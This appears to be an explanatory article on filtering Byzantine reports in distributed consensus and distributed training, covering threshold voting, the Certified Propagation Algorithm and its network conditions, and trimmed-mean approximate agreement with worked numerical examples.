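# Majority voting and trimming as filters against Byzantine reports in distributed consensus and learning

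## Byzantine reports, fault budgets and what a filter must achieve

A distributed system is a set of computers, sensors or software agents that work on a common task by exchanging messages. Some of those messages may be false because a sensor sticks, a memory chip flips a bit, or an attacker takes over a machine. Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including sending different values to different recipients, and they look for procedures that still give the other participants a sound result. Two of the simplest procedures are filters on incoming reports. A vote accepts a value once enough participants have reported exactly that value. Trimming sorts the reported numbers, discards a few of the largest and the same number of the smallest, and averages the rest. Both filters require a bound on the number of faulty participants but don't have to identify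 them.

Suppose a controller receives temperatures from five sensors, at most one of which is faulty: 19.8, 20.0, 20.1, 20.4 and 95 degrees. The 95 could be a false report, or it could be a correct reading of a fire beside that sensor, in which case the faulty sensor could be the one that sent 20.4. The plain average is 35.06, a poor summary in either case. The first four readings sum to 80.3, so a faulty fifth sensor with access to them can produce any average u by reporting 5u − 80.3. For example, it can make the controller compute 0 degrees by reporting −80.3, or 50 degrees by reporting 169.7.

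### How one stubborn node captures an averaging network

Many systems have no central controller, and every participant both sends and receives reports. The usual model is a directed network in which each node is a participant and an arrow from node j to node i means that i receives j's reports directly. Node j is then an in-neighbour of i, and the number of i's in-neighbours is its in-degree, d. In each synchronous round, every node sends its current value, collects the values of its in-neighbours and computes a new value before the next round starts.

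In plain averaging, each node replaces its value with a weighted average of its own value and the d values it received, for instance with weight 1/(d+1) on each. If every node follows this rule and at least one node can reach all the others along the arrows, the values converge to a common number.

Under averaging, a single node that never updates can pull the honest nodes to its own value. Suppose two honest nodes start at 0 and 1, a third always reports 10, and each honest node averages all three values every round. Both honest nodes are at 3.67 after one round, 5.78 after two and 7.19 after three. Their distance from 10 continues to shrink by a third each round and is below 0.003 after twenty rounds.

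Pasqualetti, Bicchi and Bullo (2010) prove the general case in *Consensus Computation in Unreliable Networks*. If we subtract the stubborn node's value c from every node's value, the differences follow the same averaging rule because the weights sum to 1, except that the stubborn node's difference stays at 0. Honest nodes keep averaging their differences with one another and, directly or through intermediaries, with that 0, so their differences shrink to 0. In matrix form, if Q holds the weights that honest nodes put on each other and R holds the weights they put on the stubborn node, the honest values tend to (I − Q)⁻¹Rc. Each of these values equals c because (I − Q)⁻¹R is a column of ones.

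That limit does not depend on the honest nodes' starting values. *Robust Consensus in Distributed Networks using Total Variation* (2013) draws the same conclusion for networks with several stubborn nodes, whose values alone determine where the honest nodes end up. If the stubborn nodes disagree with each other, the honest nodes may not reach agreement. *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries* (2012) shows the effect in a simulated network of 14 nodes. The honest values lay between 0 and 1, the best-connected node turned malicious and aimed for 2, and under plain averaging every other node followed it to 2. A sensor with a frozen reading does the same damage by accident.

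### Kinds of fault and fault budgets

An honest node follows the protocol, and the literature distinguishes two kinds of node that may not. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues define both in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, and most later work on trimming uses their definitions. A malicious node may compute its value in any way but sends the same value to all its neighbours. A Byzantine node may also send different values to different neighbours, so every malicious node is Byzantine, but not the other way round. Which model fits depends mostly on the channel. All neighbours receive the same value if nodes broadcast by radio or observe each other directly, whereas a node with a separate point-to-point link to each neighbour can send them different values.

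In both models faulty nodes may collude, and proofs usually assume they have full knowledge of the network, the algorithm and every other node's values. This is pessimistic for a fault such as a frozen sensor, but a guarantee that holds against such an adversary also covers accidental faults. Synchronous systems do not need to treat silence as a separate kind of fault, because a node that does not receive an expected message can substitute a default value.

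Suppose a system has n nodes, of which b are actually faulty. Nobody running the system knows b, so the designer chooses a fault budget f, the largest number of false reporters the filter is set to withstand. The filter's guarantees hold only while b ≤ f, but setting f too high makes the filter discard honest information.

A fault budget can apply to the whole network or to each honest node's neighbourhood. The f-total model allows at most f faulty nodes in the network, while the f-local model allows at most f among the in-neighbours of each honest node, with no separate limit on the total. In a network of 1,000 sensors that each receive from ten others, a total budget of 2 allows two faults, but a local budget of 2 could allow two hundred, provided that no honest sensor receives from more than two of them. The local model also requires nodes to know less about the network. In *Robustness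 of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries* (Zhang and Sundaram, 2011), the local bound is all that a node knows about the network beyond its own neighbourhood.

LeBlanc and colleagues add a fraction-based budget, which caps the faulty share of each honest node's in-neighbours. It suits networks with very uneven in-degrees. At a cap of 10 per cent, a node with 10 in-neighbours must tolerate up to one false report, and a node with 200 must tolerate up to twenty.

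### Agreement and validity

The difficulty in consensus is achieving agreement and validity together. Agreement requires the honest nodes to end up with the same value. Validity requires their outputs to stay within the honest range, the interval from the smallest to the largest honest input. Either condition is trivial to satisfy alone, since nodes that always output zero agree and nodes that never change their values stay within the honest range.

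Exact agreement means that honest nodes hold identical values after a finite number of rounds, which replicated computers need in order to issue the same command. Approximate agreement requires only that the honest values become arbitrarily close, given enough rounds. *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* (Vaidya, Tseng and Liang, 2012) defines U[t] and μ[t] as the largest and smallest honest values after round t. Convergence means that U[t] − μ[t] tends to 0, and validity means that U[t] ≤ U[0] and μ[t] ≥ μ[0] for all t. Because the paper's nodes remember only their current value, any round can be treated as the first, so validity also means that the honest range cannot widen from one round to the next.

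Validity only requires the honest nodes' values to stay within the range of their initial values. LeBlanc and colleagues return to the 14-node network and replace plain averaging with a trimming rule. The malicious node can no longer pull the others to 2, but it can still bring the whole network to any value between 0 and 1 by starting at that value and staying there. Validity permits this, and the harm depends on how far the honest values spread. If honest thermometers read between 19.8 and 20.4, any value in that range is acceptable, but if honest inputs already cover the whole scale, validity excludes nothing.

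A stricter target than validity is the exact average of the honest starting values. Ramos, Silvestre and colleagues (2025) pursue it in *Average consensus with resilience and privacy guarantees without losing accuracy* for faulty nodes that settle on constant values. Their method requires each node to know who belongs to the network and to run a separate averaging process for every possible set of up to f suspects. Voting and trimming aim only for validity, but they need little computation and only local information.

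### The limit of one third

According to Lamport's note on the history of the problem, engineers generally assumed before 1980 that three processors could tolerate one faulty processor. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, proved otherwise. In their problem, every honest node must obtain the same list of all nodes' values, and the entry for each honest node must be that node's true value. Without signatures, this is possible if and only if n ≥ 3f + 1.

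The name "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 retelling of the problem by Lamport, Shostak and Pease. A commander orders two lieutenants to attack or to retreat. Loyal lieutenants must act alike, and they must carry out the order if the commander is loyal. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack", but Lieutenant 2 reports having been told "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is a traitor who invented the message, or the commander is a traitor who sent conflicting orders. Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which from the messages, and must attack because the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat if that was the order received. If the commander is the traitor, the two loyal lieutenants therefore fail to act alike.

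Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust informal arguments of this sort and refer them to the 1980 proof, which shows that more rounds of messages, even infinitely many, do not help. A simulation argument extends the result to larger numbers. If some procedure let 3f nodes cope with f faults, three computers could run it by each simulating a group of f nodes. One faulty computer would then amount to f faulty nodes, which the procedure can handle. The three computers could therefore cope with one fault, which is impossible.

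Four nodes can reach agreement when one of them is faulty. They exchange values in one round and relay what they received in the next, so each node holds three reports of every other node's value. For each of those values, the node records the majority report, or a default if no two reports match. For a larger number of faulty nodes f, the 1980 procedure takes f + 1 rounds.

Lamport and colleagues show that approximate agreement is no easier than exact agreement. In their argument, the commander sends a time, 1:00 for attack or 2:00 for retreat, and a hypothetical method brings loyal lieutenants within ten minutes of each other and of a loyal commander's time. A lieutenant who obtains a time of 1:10 or earlier attacks, and one who obtains 1:50 or later retreats. One in between copies the other lieutenant's decision, or retreats if the other is also undecided. The method would then solve the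 exact problem for three generals, one of them a traitor, which is impossible. Vaidya and colleagues derive the same bound, n > 3f, for procedures in which nodes repeatedly update a single number. If some nodes cannot communicate directly, the layout of the network imposes further conditions. For purely local filters, the relevant property is robustness, a measure of how much information each part of the network receives directly from outside.

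The bound depends on faulty nodes being able to send different values to different recipients. If every node receives from every other and each faulty node sends the same value to all, the honest nodes hold identical lists after one round, and any fixed rule applied to the list gives exact agreement however many nodes are faulty. Signatures have a similar effect on relayed messages, because a node can misstate its own value but cannot alter another node's without exposing itself. Pease and colleagues show that honest nodes can then compile identical lists for any number of faults. These lists may still contain many false entries, and a majority or median of such a list is sound only if honest values outnumber false ones. That requires 2f + 1 nodes, the figure Lamport's note gives for systems with signatures.

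### Distributed training

The problem returned in machine learning in a different form. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, often billions of numbers, to reduce a loss that measures its errors on data. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. Training repeatedly computes a gradient on a sample of data and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction.

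A server can divide this work among several workers to speed it up, or to use data that must stay where they are. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, describe the standard round for n workers, of which b < n/2 are Byzantine. The server sends the current parameters x to all workers. Each honest worker returns a gradient computed on its own data, and each Byzantine worker returns an arbitrary vector. The server combines the n vectors into one vector g with an aggregation rule, replaces x by x − γg, where γ is the step size, and starts the next round. The server aims to minimise the average loss of the honest workers only, because a Byzantine worker's data may be worthless. Ruan and colleagues list hardware faults and poisoned data among the causes of Byzantine behaviour, so a Byzantine worker may not be an attacker.

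The average, the traditional aggregation rule, fails here for the same reason it did with the thermometers. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that a single Byzantine worker can force any weighted sum with non-zero weights to equal any vector U. With n workers and a plain average, it sends nU minus the sum of the other workers' gradients. Setting that worker's weight to zero would stop the attack, but the server would first have to know which worker is Byzantine.

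A trusted server changes how many faults can be tolerated. It receives one copy of each report, so a worker cannot send conflicting reports to different recipients, and its decision binds all workers. The server then only has to get close to the honest average. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, show that any rule whose error is bounded relative to the spread of the honest vectors needs n > 2f. With n = 2f, the server might receive f copies of one vector and f of another, and it could not tell from the vectors which group is honest. If there is no server and workers combine their in-neighbours' reports themselves, a Byzantine worker can again send different reports to different workers.

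Papers on training often state the budget as a share δ of all workers. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (2026), for instance, requires a robust rule to estimate the honest average with an error of order δ. This share can be misleading when only some workers report in each round, because a small random sample may be mostly Byzantine even if Byzantine workers are rare overall. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) notes that earlier analyses avoided this problem by assuming more participants per round than there are Byzantine workers in total. It presents a method that converges even if the server samples a single worker, which may be Byzantine.

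Honest gradients also differ from one another because workers draw different samples and their data may come from different sources (heterogeneity). The more honest gradients vary, the easier it is for a false gradient to look ordinary.

### Discrete and numerical reports

The choice of filter depends on what the nodes report. An order to attack, a class label or the result of a deterministic computation is discrete, and honest nodes with the same information send identical reports, so it makes sense to count matching ones. Counting doesn't work for the thermometers because each of the five readings occurs once, so 95 gets as many votes as 20.1.

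Trimming discards the largest and smallest values, so it works on numbers but not on labels, which have no order. It is an old tool of robust statistics that researchers studying approximate agreement adopted for networks with Byzantine nodes. With f = 1, the controller drops 19.8 and 95 and averages the other three readings to 20.17, which lies within the honest range whichever of the five sensors was faulty. Some reports, such as gradients, allow either trimming or voting. A server can trim gradients one coordinate at a time, or it can keep only the sign of each coordinate and let the workers vote.

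## Majority and threshold votes over in-neighbours' reports

Threshold votes rely on the fact that if at most f of a node's in-neighbours are faulty and f + 1 of them report the same value, at least one of those f + 1 is honest. This holds even if the faulty nodes collude, and the node doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the network. A lower threshold wouldn't guarantee an honest report, because all f faulty in-neighbours could report the same false value.

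The node also needs enough in-neighbours for a true value to reach the threshold. Suppose all its honest in-neighbours report the same value v. Then at least d − f of its d in-neighbours report v. If d ≥ 2f + 1, v has a majority and at least f + 1 votes, which meets the threshold. If d = 2f, the vote can end in a tie of f against f.

### When honest reports differ

The guarantee for majority votes depends on honest nodes agreeing. Suppose f = 2 and a node has three honest in-neighbours that report A, A and B. If two faulty in-neighbours also report B, then B wins by three votes to two, although most of the honest in-neighbours reported A. A threshold of f + 1 = 3 also selects B, which shows that at least one honest in-neighbour reported B, but not that most of them did.

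Let a be the number of honest votes for the leading value and c the number for the runner-up. Faulty nodes do the most damage by all voting for the runner-up, which raises its total to c + f. The leading value is certain to win only if a > c + f, so its lead among honest votes must exceed f. With f = 2, an honest vote of four to one is safe, but three to one could end in a tie. If honest nodes are unanimous, c is 0 and the condition reduces to a > f, which d ≥ 2f + 1 ensures.

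A node sees only the combined totals, so it cannot check the honest lead directly, but a large enough total guarantees one. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) applies this argument to votes among language-model agents. If C out of n reporters report a value, at least C − f of them are honest, and at most n − C honest reporters report something else. The value therefore has a majority among honest reporters whenever C − f > n − C, or C > (n + f)/2. For n = 10 and f = 2 this takes seven votes, which leave at least five honest reporters in favour and at most three against. With six votes the honest reporters could be split four to four. The paper's experiments used a quorum of 2f + 1 = 5, two votes fewer than the guarantee requires.

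A node needs fewer matching votes when it knows in advance that honest nodes agree. With five reporters and f = 2, it needs three matching votes if it knows that honest reports must be identical, and four if it doesn't. Threshold votes are therefore most useful where the protocol makes honest nodes repeat the same value.

### The Certified Propagation Algorithm

Broadcasting a message through a network is such a case. One node, the source, has a value that every honest node should obtain, but most nodes do not receive from the source directly and must rely on others to pass the value on. The source is honest, and at most f of each honest node's in-neighbours are faulty. Koo proposed a voting procedure for this problem in 2004, for radio networks laid out on a grid. Pelc and Peleg extended it to arbitrary networks in 2005 and named it the Certified Propagation Algorithm (CPA). Tseng, Vaidya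 and Bhandari (2012), in *Broadcast Using Certified Propagation Algorithm in Presence of Byzantine Faults*, give its rules as follows:

1. The source accepts its own value in round 0.
2. A node that accepts a value sends it to all its out-neighbours in the next round and then stops.
3. A node that receives a value directly from the source accepts it.
4. Any other node accepts a value once f + 1 distinct in-neighbours have sent it, counting all rounds so far.

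Under these rules no honest node ever accepts a false value. If any did, the first to do so could not have received the value from the source, so f + 1 in-neighbours must have sent it. At least one of them was honest and had therefore accepted the value earlier, which contradicts the assumption that this node was the first.

This argument requires that a node can tell who sent each message. Bonomi, Farina and Tixeuil (2018) point out in *Reliable Broadcast in Dynamic Networks with Locally Bounded Byzantine Failures* that a faulty node able to impersonate others could supply all f + 1 reports by itself. A link that alters messages in transit behaves like an additional faulty node.

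Whether the true value reaches everyone depends on the network. Zhang and Sundaram construct an eight-node example for f = 1, with all links bidirectional. Nodes 1 to 5 are all linked to one another. Node 6 is linked to 2, 3 and 4, node 7 to 3, 4 and 5, and node 8 to 3, 4, 6 and 7. Let node 1 be the source with value x, and let node 3 be Byzantine and send y to everyone.

In round 1, nodes 2, 4 and 5 receive x from the source and accept it. In round 2 they pass it on. Node 6 receives x from 2 and 4, node 7 receives it from 4 and 5, and both accept because they have two matching reports. Node 8 has one report of x, from node 4, and one of y, from node 3, so it waits. In round 3 it receives x from 6 and 7 and accepts.

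If we remove the link between 2 and 6, node 6 has to wait longer for its second report of x, which eventually comes from node 8. If we also remove the link between 5 and 7, the message stops spreading after round 1.

| Round | All links present | Without 2–6 | Without 2–6 and 5–7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4 and 5 accept | 2, 4 and 5 accept | 2, 4 and 5 accept |
| 2 | 6 and 7 accept | 7 accepts | nobody accepts |
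| 3 | 8 accepts | 8 accepts | nobody accepts |
| 4 | finished | 6 accepts | nobody accepts |

In the last column, nodes 6, 7 and 8 each hold a single report of x, from node 4. Node 8 is waiting for 6 or 7, and both are waiting for 8. Node 3 could cause the same failure by sending nothing. Every node in this network has at least 2f + 1 = 3 in-neighbours, so meeting that bound does not guarantee delivery. A node's honest in-neighbours must also be able to accept the value before it does.

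### The exact network condition

Tseng and colleagues turn this requirement into a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. Divide the nodes into three groups, F, L and R, such that:

- F is a possible set of faulty nodes, meaning that no node outside F has more than f in-neighbours in F;
- L contains the source;
- R contains at least one node.

CPA delivers the message to every honest node, whatever the faulty nodes do, if and only if in every such division R contains an out-neighbour of the source or a node with at least f + 1 in-neighbours in L. If L is the set of honest nodes that have accepted and R is the set still waiting, this condition guarantees that at least one waiting node can always accept next.

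The proof that the condition is necessary assumes that CPA works in the network and that, for an arbitrary division, all the nodes in F send nothing. Since CPA works, the nodes in R eventually accept the source's value. A node in R that accepts it no later than any other must have received it either from the source or from f + 1 in-neighbours that had already accepted it. Those in-neighbours cannot be in R, where no node accepted earlier, or in F, where no node sends anything. They must all be in L, so the condition holds.

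For the converse, suppose the condition holds and let F be the nodes that are actually faulty. After any round, let L be the honest nodes that have accepted the true value and R the honest nodes that have not. If R is not empty, then by the condition some node in R hears from the source or has f + 1 in-neighbours in L. That node accepts by the next round. Since at least one honest node accepts per round, the broadcast ends within n rounds.

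The stalled network violates the condition with F = {3}, L = {1, 2, 4, 5} and R = {6, 7, 8}. No node in R receives messages directly from the source, and each has only node 4 as an in-neighbour in L.

Pelc and Peleg's earlier condition was sufficient but stricter than necessary. It requires every node without a direct link to the source to have more than 2f neighbours that are closer to the source than it is. In the full eight-node network, node 8 has only two such neighbours, 3 and 4, so the network fails the condition even though the broadcast succeeds. Zhang and Sundaram built the example to show this gap. The network satisfies their own sufficient condition, strong (2f + 1)-robustness, which requires every non-empty group of nodes to contain either a node with 2f + 1 neighbours outside the group or a node with links to everyone outside it.

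Pagourtzis, Panagiotakos and Sakavalas (2017), in *Reliable broadcast with respect to topology knowledge*, show that checking the exact condition is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large network. An attacker with limited computing power has the same difficulty finding the best nodes to corrupt.

Bonomi and colleagues describe a quicker test that settles many cases. The test puts the source in level 0 and its neighbours in level 1, then keeps adding any node that has at least k neighbours in the levels already built. If this process reaches every node when k = 2f + 1, the broadcast always succeeds, since at most f of those neighbours are faulty. If it misses any node when k = f + 1, success is not guaranteed. Networks that pass with f + 1 but fail with 2f + 1 require a separate check for each possible placement of the faulty nodes. The stalled network is one of these.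 It passes with k = 2 because nodes 6, 7 and 8 all have links to 3 and 4, and the failure appears only when we remove node 3.

### Whether another algorithm could do better

Pagourtzis and colleagues prove that CPA is not too strict compared with other algorithms whose nodes know only their own neighbours and the identity of the source. If any such algorithm delivers the message in a given network, and never leads an honest node to accept a false value in any network within the fault budget, then CPA delivers the message in that network too.

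The proof constructs two situations that the waiting nodes cannot distinguish. If CPA can stall, a set of nodes separates some waiting nodes from the source. This set splits into T, whose nodes could all be faulty, and H, which contains at most f neighbours of each waiting node. In the first situation, the source sends 0, and T is faulty but behaves as though the source had sent 1. In the second, the source sends 1, and H is faulty but behaves as though the source had sent 0. The second situation may require a network with fewer links around H, to keep H within the fault budget, but the waiting nodes cannot detect this difference. They receive the same messages in both situations, so any rule that lets them accept the correct value in the first makes them accept a false one in the second.

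In the stalled eight-node network, T is node 3 and H is node 4. Nodes 6, 7 and 8 have no other connection to the source, so they could not work out which of the two is lying even with a complete map of the network. A map can help in other networks. Pagourtzis and colleagues present an algorithm for nodes that know the whole layout. It succeeds in every network where success is possible with that knowledge, but its acceptance rule involves an NP-hard calculation.

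### Voting without knowing f

CPA needs a value for f. If the value is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, honest nodes can wait forever. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose a variant, CPA-P, that needs only the number of nodes n. Each node runs a separate copy of CPA for every value t from 0 to n and labels each copy's messages with its t. In copy t, a node records a value once t + 1 in-neighbours have sent that value with label t. After n rounds, the node accepts the value recorded under the largest t, ignoring copies that recorded nothing.

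Choosing the entry with the largest t works because faulty nodes can deceive honest ones only in copies where t is below the true local bound f. If the network can tolerate f local faults, every node records the correct value at t = f. At larger t, a node records either the correct value or nothing, so the entry with the largest t is always correct. In the full eight-node network, node 6 may record the false value y at t = 0, but it then records x at t = 1 from nodes 2 and 4, and this entry takes precedence.

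The condition on the network matters more for CPA-P than for ordinary CPA. In the stalled network, node 6 records nothing at t = 1 and falls back on t = 0, where node 3 can make it record the false value y by sending y before any honest node reports. Under CPA, node 6 would record no value at all. A designer who is unsure of the network's layout is therefore better off guessing f conservatively.

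Nodes do not need to know n or f if they can all communicate directly in synchronous rounds. Khanchandani and Wattenhofer (2021), in *Byzantine Agreement with Unknown Participants and Failures*, replace fixed thresholds with fractions of the number of nodes each node has heard from. Every honest node sends a message in the first round, so each node's count includes all the honest nodes and at most f faulty ones. If n > 3f, less than a third of the counted nodes are faulty. Matching reports from a third of them must therefore include an honest one, and unanimous honest nodes always make up more than two thirds. In the paper's broadcast procedure, a node repeats a message after hearing it from a third of the counted nodes and accepts it after hearing it from two thirds. A faulty node cannot distort the vote by staying silent throughout, because it is then left out of the count. They also prove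 that agreement is impossible without synchronous rounds if nodes know neither n nor f.

The threshold can also vary within a network. Pagourtzis and colleagues let each node v use its own bound t(v) and wait for t(v) + 1 matching reports. Tseng and colleagues replace the number with a list of the sets of nodes that might fail together. A node then accepts a value when the nodes reporting it could not all be faulty. For instance, if ten machines share one power supply, the designer can put them in a single set, and a node would not accept a value reported only by those ten.

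### Networks that change during the broadcast

CPA as described assumes that links stay in place, and Bonomi and colleagues give an example in which they do not. The source and four other nodes, one of them Byzantine, form a network in which CPA would succeed if all the links existed at the same time. But node 3 has no link to the source when the source broadcasts, and the link between nodes 3 and 4 disappears before node 3 could have accepted anything, so neither node ever accepts the message.

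Their remedy is for every node that has accepted a value to keep resending it, in case a new link appears. The argument that no honest node accepts a false value still applies, because it does not depend on timing. But delivery now requires links to appear in a suitable order and last long enough for a message to cross. If every link reappears within a time Δ, a message takes at most δ to cross a link, and the fixed network made up of all these links meets CPA's condition, then the broadcast finishes within time n(δ + Δ).

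More recent work on changing networks has also limited the number of faulty nodes in the network as a whole. *On the Solvability of Byzantine-tolerant Reliable Communication in Dynamic Networks* (2025) identifies classes of changing networks in which all honest nodes can communicate reliably. Checking that a network belongs to one of these classes takes polynomial time. For fixed networks with at most f faulty nodes in total, Dolev's standard result is that reliable broadcast is possible if and only if removing any 2f nodes leaves the network connected. *From Bracha to Coded MBRB* (2026), a benchmark of broadcast implementations, describes Dolev's method as the basis for reliable communication between nodes without direct links.

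### Voting on relayed copies

In CPA a node counts only what its in-neighbours have accepted. It can learn more if they also relay what they heard from others. Bhandari and Vaidya (2005), in *On Reliable Broadcast in a Radio Network*, measure the benefit on Koo's grid, where each node's transmissions reach a square extending r steps in every direction. In their protocol, nodes relay reports over up to four hops and attach the path each report has taken. A receiver believes that a distant node accepted a value if it gets f + 1 reports of this along paths that share no intermediate nodes and all lie within a single neighbourhood. At most f of those paths can contain a faulty node, so at least one contains none.

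For r = 10, a neighbourhood contains 441 nodes. Bhandari and Vaidya showed that CPA succeeds with up to 66 faulty nodes per neighbourhood, and the protocol with relayed reports with up to 104. Koo had already shown that no protocol can guarantee success with 105. Relaying therefore achieves the best possible tolerance, just under a quarter of each neighbourhood, but requires many more messages.

*Resilient Average Consensus with Adversaries via Distributed Detection and Recovery* (Yuan and Ishii, 2024) uses relayed copies for a different purpose, to detect nodes that break the averaging rule. The honest nodes aim for the exact average of their starting values, and the faulty nodes are malicious but not Byzantine.

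In this scheme, every node broadcasts its new value and the inputs it used to calculate it. A receiver i can then repeat the calculation of its in-neighbour j. But j may misreport an input from some node h to make a false result look correct, so i needs h's true value to check j. If h is also an in-neighbour of i, then i has that value. Otherwise, i takes a majority vote among the copies relayed by nodes that receive from h and send to i.

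At least 2f + 1 nodes must act as relays between h and i. At most f of them are malicious, so at least f + 1 copies are correct and identical. With only 2f relays, f malicious nodes could send matching false copies against f true ones and leave i with a tie. The vote also relies on h sending the same value to every relay. A Byzantine h could send different values to different relays, and the honest copies would no longer match.

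Each node keeps running totals of what it has received from each in-neighbour and of what it has sent. When node i detects a malicious in-neighbour, it subtracts everything it received from that node and ignores it from then on. If the malicious node is also an out-neighbour, i adds back everything it sent there. These corrections restore the sum of the honest nodes' starting values. The honest nodes then converge to the average of those values, provided that they can all still reach one another without going through malicious nodes.

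Yuan and Ishii test the scheme in a network of six nodes. Five are honest and start at 9, 7, 1, 3 and 4. The sixth follows the rules at first, then misreports a past value of node 2. With all the required links in place, the sixth node's neighbours detect the false report and the honest nodes converge to 4.8, the correct average. When three links are removed, only nodes 2 and 4 can detect the false report, and it misleads the other three honest nodes.

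In a 14-node simulation, one malicious node behaves correctly until the others have nearly converged to about 6.385, an average that includes its starting value. It then attacks. Because the running totals go back to the start, the honest nodes still remove its entire contribution and settle at their own average of 6.75, so the attacker gains nothing by waiting.

The scheme requires a locally dense network. In a two-way network, any two nodes that share a neighbour must either be directly linked or share at least 2f + 1 neighbours. Unless every node is linked to all the others, each needs at least 2f + 1 in-neighbours. Yuan and Ishii meet the condition in large networks by arranging nodes in layers of 2f + 1 and linking each node to every node in the adjacent layers. A node in an inner layer then has 4f + 2 neighbours, which is 6 for f = 1 and 22 for f = 5, however many layers there are.

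Yuan and Ishii's scheme still uses far fewer resources than spreading every starting value through the whole network. They compare it with a 2019 method by Dibaji, Safi and Ishii in which each node uses a CPA-like vote to confirm and store the starting values of all the others. In the newer scheme, a node stores information only about nodes up to two hops away.

Neither method can detect a node that lies about its starting value and then follows the rules. Such a node is indistinguishable from an honest node with an unusual measurement, and the final average includes its value. Yuan and Ishii suggest setting a range of plausible starting values in advance and treating any node that starts outside it as malicious.

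### Why votes need exact matches

Nodes in Yuan and Ishii's network can vote on real numbers because relays copy each number exactly. Voting also works on a number that CPA passes on from a source, for the same reason. Repeating a neighbour's calculation requires some care, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the result, and an exact comparison would then flag an honest node.

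Independent measurements, such as the earlier thermometer readings, do not match in this way, and colluding nodes can exploit this. If f = 2 and three honest thermometers read 19.8, 20.0 and 20.1 degrees, two false reports of 95 make 95 the most common value. A threshold vote avoids that error but accepts no value.

Rounding to whole degrees solves this case because all three honest readings become 20. But honest readings of 20.4, 20.4 and 20.6 round to 20, 20 and 21, the same A, A, B split as before, and two false reports of 21 win the vote. The error is small because an honest node also reported the winning value. If the honest readings rounded to 19, 20 and 21, two false reports of 95 would win again. Wider rounding intervals make such splits rarer but the answer less precise, and readings close to a boundary can still round to different values.

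Nodes could also count readings as equal if they differ by at most half a degree. Then 20.0 matches 20.4 and 20.4 matches 20.8, but 20.0 does not match 20.8, so the readings no longer fall into clear groups to count. Zhang and Sundaram's nodes count identical reports when passing on a source's value, but discard extreme values when agreeing on a measurement.

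## Discarding the f largest and f smallest values at one node

Dolev, Lynch and colleagues (1985) worked out how to use trimming against Byzantine nodes in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, which the *Journal of the ACM* published in 1986. In their synchronous setting every node has a link to every other, and there are n ≥ 3f + 1 nodes. The honest nodes must end up within a chosen distance ε of each other without leaving the honest range. In each round, an honest node takes these steps:

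1. It sends its value to all nodes, including itself.
2. It collects n values, using a default for any that are missing.
3. It sorts them and discards the f largest and the f smallest.
4. From the remaining n − 2f values it selects the smallest and every f-th value after that. The average of the selected values is its new value.

Suppose n = 7 and f = 2, and a node collects 3, 10, 11, 12, 14, 15 and 90. It discards 3, 10, 15 and 90, which leaves 11, 12 and 14. It then selects 11 and 14 and takes their mean, 12.5, as its new value.

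### How fast the honest values converge

The number of selected values is c = ⌊(n − 2f − 1)/f⌋ + 1, and the range of honest values shrinks by at least a factor of c in every round. For example, c is 2 with the minimum of 3f + 1 nodes, and 9 with 101 nodes and f = 10.

Two honest nodes p and q receive the same values from all honest nodes, so their lists differ in at most f entries, both before and after trimming. If p's first selected value were larger than q's second, which is at position f + 1 in q's trimmed list, then q would have at least f + 1 entries smaller than everything in p's list, contradicting this bound. The gap between p's and q's first selected values therefore ends no later than the gap between their second selected values begins, and the same argument applies to each later pair. All c gaps fit into the honest range without overlapping, so the two averages differ by at most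 1/c of that range.

Averaging all the values left after trimming would converge more slowly in the worst case. With n = 31 and f = 10, eleven values remain, and faulty nodes can make ten of them differ between p and q. The two averages can then differ by 10/11 of the range of honest values, whereas averaging only every tenth remaining value keeps the difference to at most half that range.

The nodes also need a stopping rule. Each one measures the spread δ of the values it received in the first round and runs for log_c(δ/ε) rounds, rounded up. Suppose the five thermometers from the opening example exchange readings with one another until they agree to within 0.01 degrees, with c = 3. The four honest readings span 0.6 degrees, which would take four rounds, but a false reading of 95 raises the number to nine, and one of 95 million raises it to 21. Faulty nodes can thus delay the end by any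 number of rounds, but each extra round requires a false value about three times as large. Honest nodes may compute different stopping times, so one that stops early tags its final value to let the others keep using it. Even the earliest stopping time is late enough, because every node's δ is at least as large as the spread of the honest values.

Dolev and colleagues also show that no rule can guarantee faster convergence in a single round if its output must always stay within the honest range. For n = 4 and f = 1, consider the lists (0, 0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 1). The rule must return 0 for the first list, because the 1 could be false, and 1 for the last list, because the 0 could be false. Its output must therefore change by at least 1/2 between two consecutive lists. A Byzantine node can give those two lists to different honest nodes by sending 0 to one and 1 to the other.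 The proof does not show whether faulty nodes can force this worst case in every round.

### The pairing argument

The range of honest values never widens in this algorithm, and looking at a single node is enough to show why. The node has d ≥ 2f + 1 in-neighbours, at most f of them faulty. It sorts their d reports, discards the f largest and f smallest, and averages the remaining d − 2f. Any false report that survives must lie between two honest reports that the node discarded.

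Suppose k false reports survive. Then at most f − k of the discarded reports are false, so the f reports discarded at the top include at least k honest ones, and so do the f discarded at the bottom. We can therefore pair each false survivor with one honest report from the top and one from the bottom, without using any honest report twice. The false survivor lies between the two, so it is within the honest range. Since every other survivor is honest, the average of the survivors is in that range too.

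For example, let three honest in-neighbours report 10, 12 and 14, let a fourth report a false value x, and let f = 1.

| False report x | Values left after trimming | Trimmed mean | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 10, 12 | 11 | −241 |
| 10 | 10, 12 | 11 | 11.5 |
| 13 | 12, 13 | 12.5 | 12.25 |
| 14 | 12, 14 | 13 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 12, 14 | 13 | 259 |

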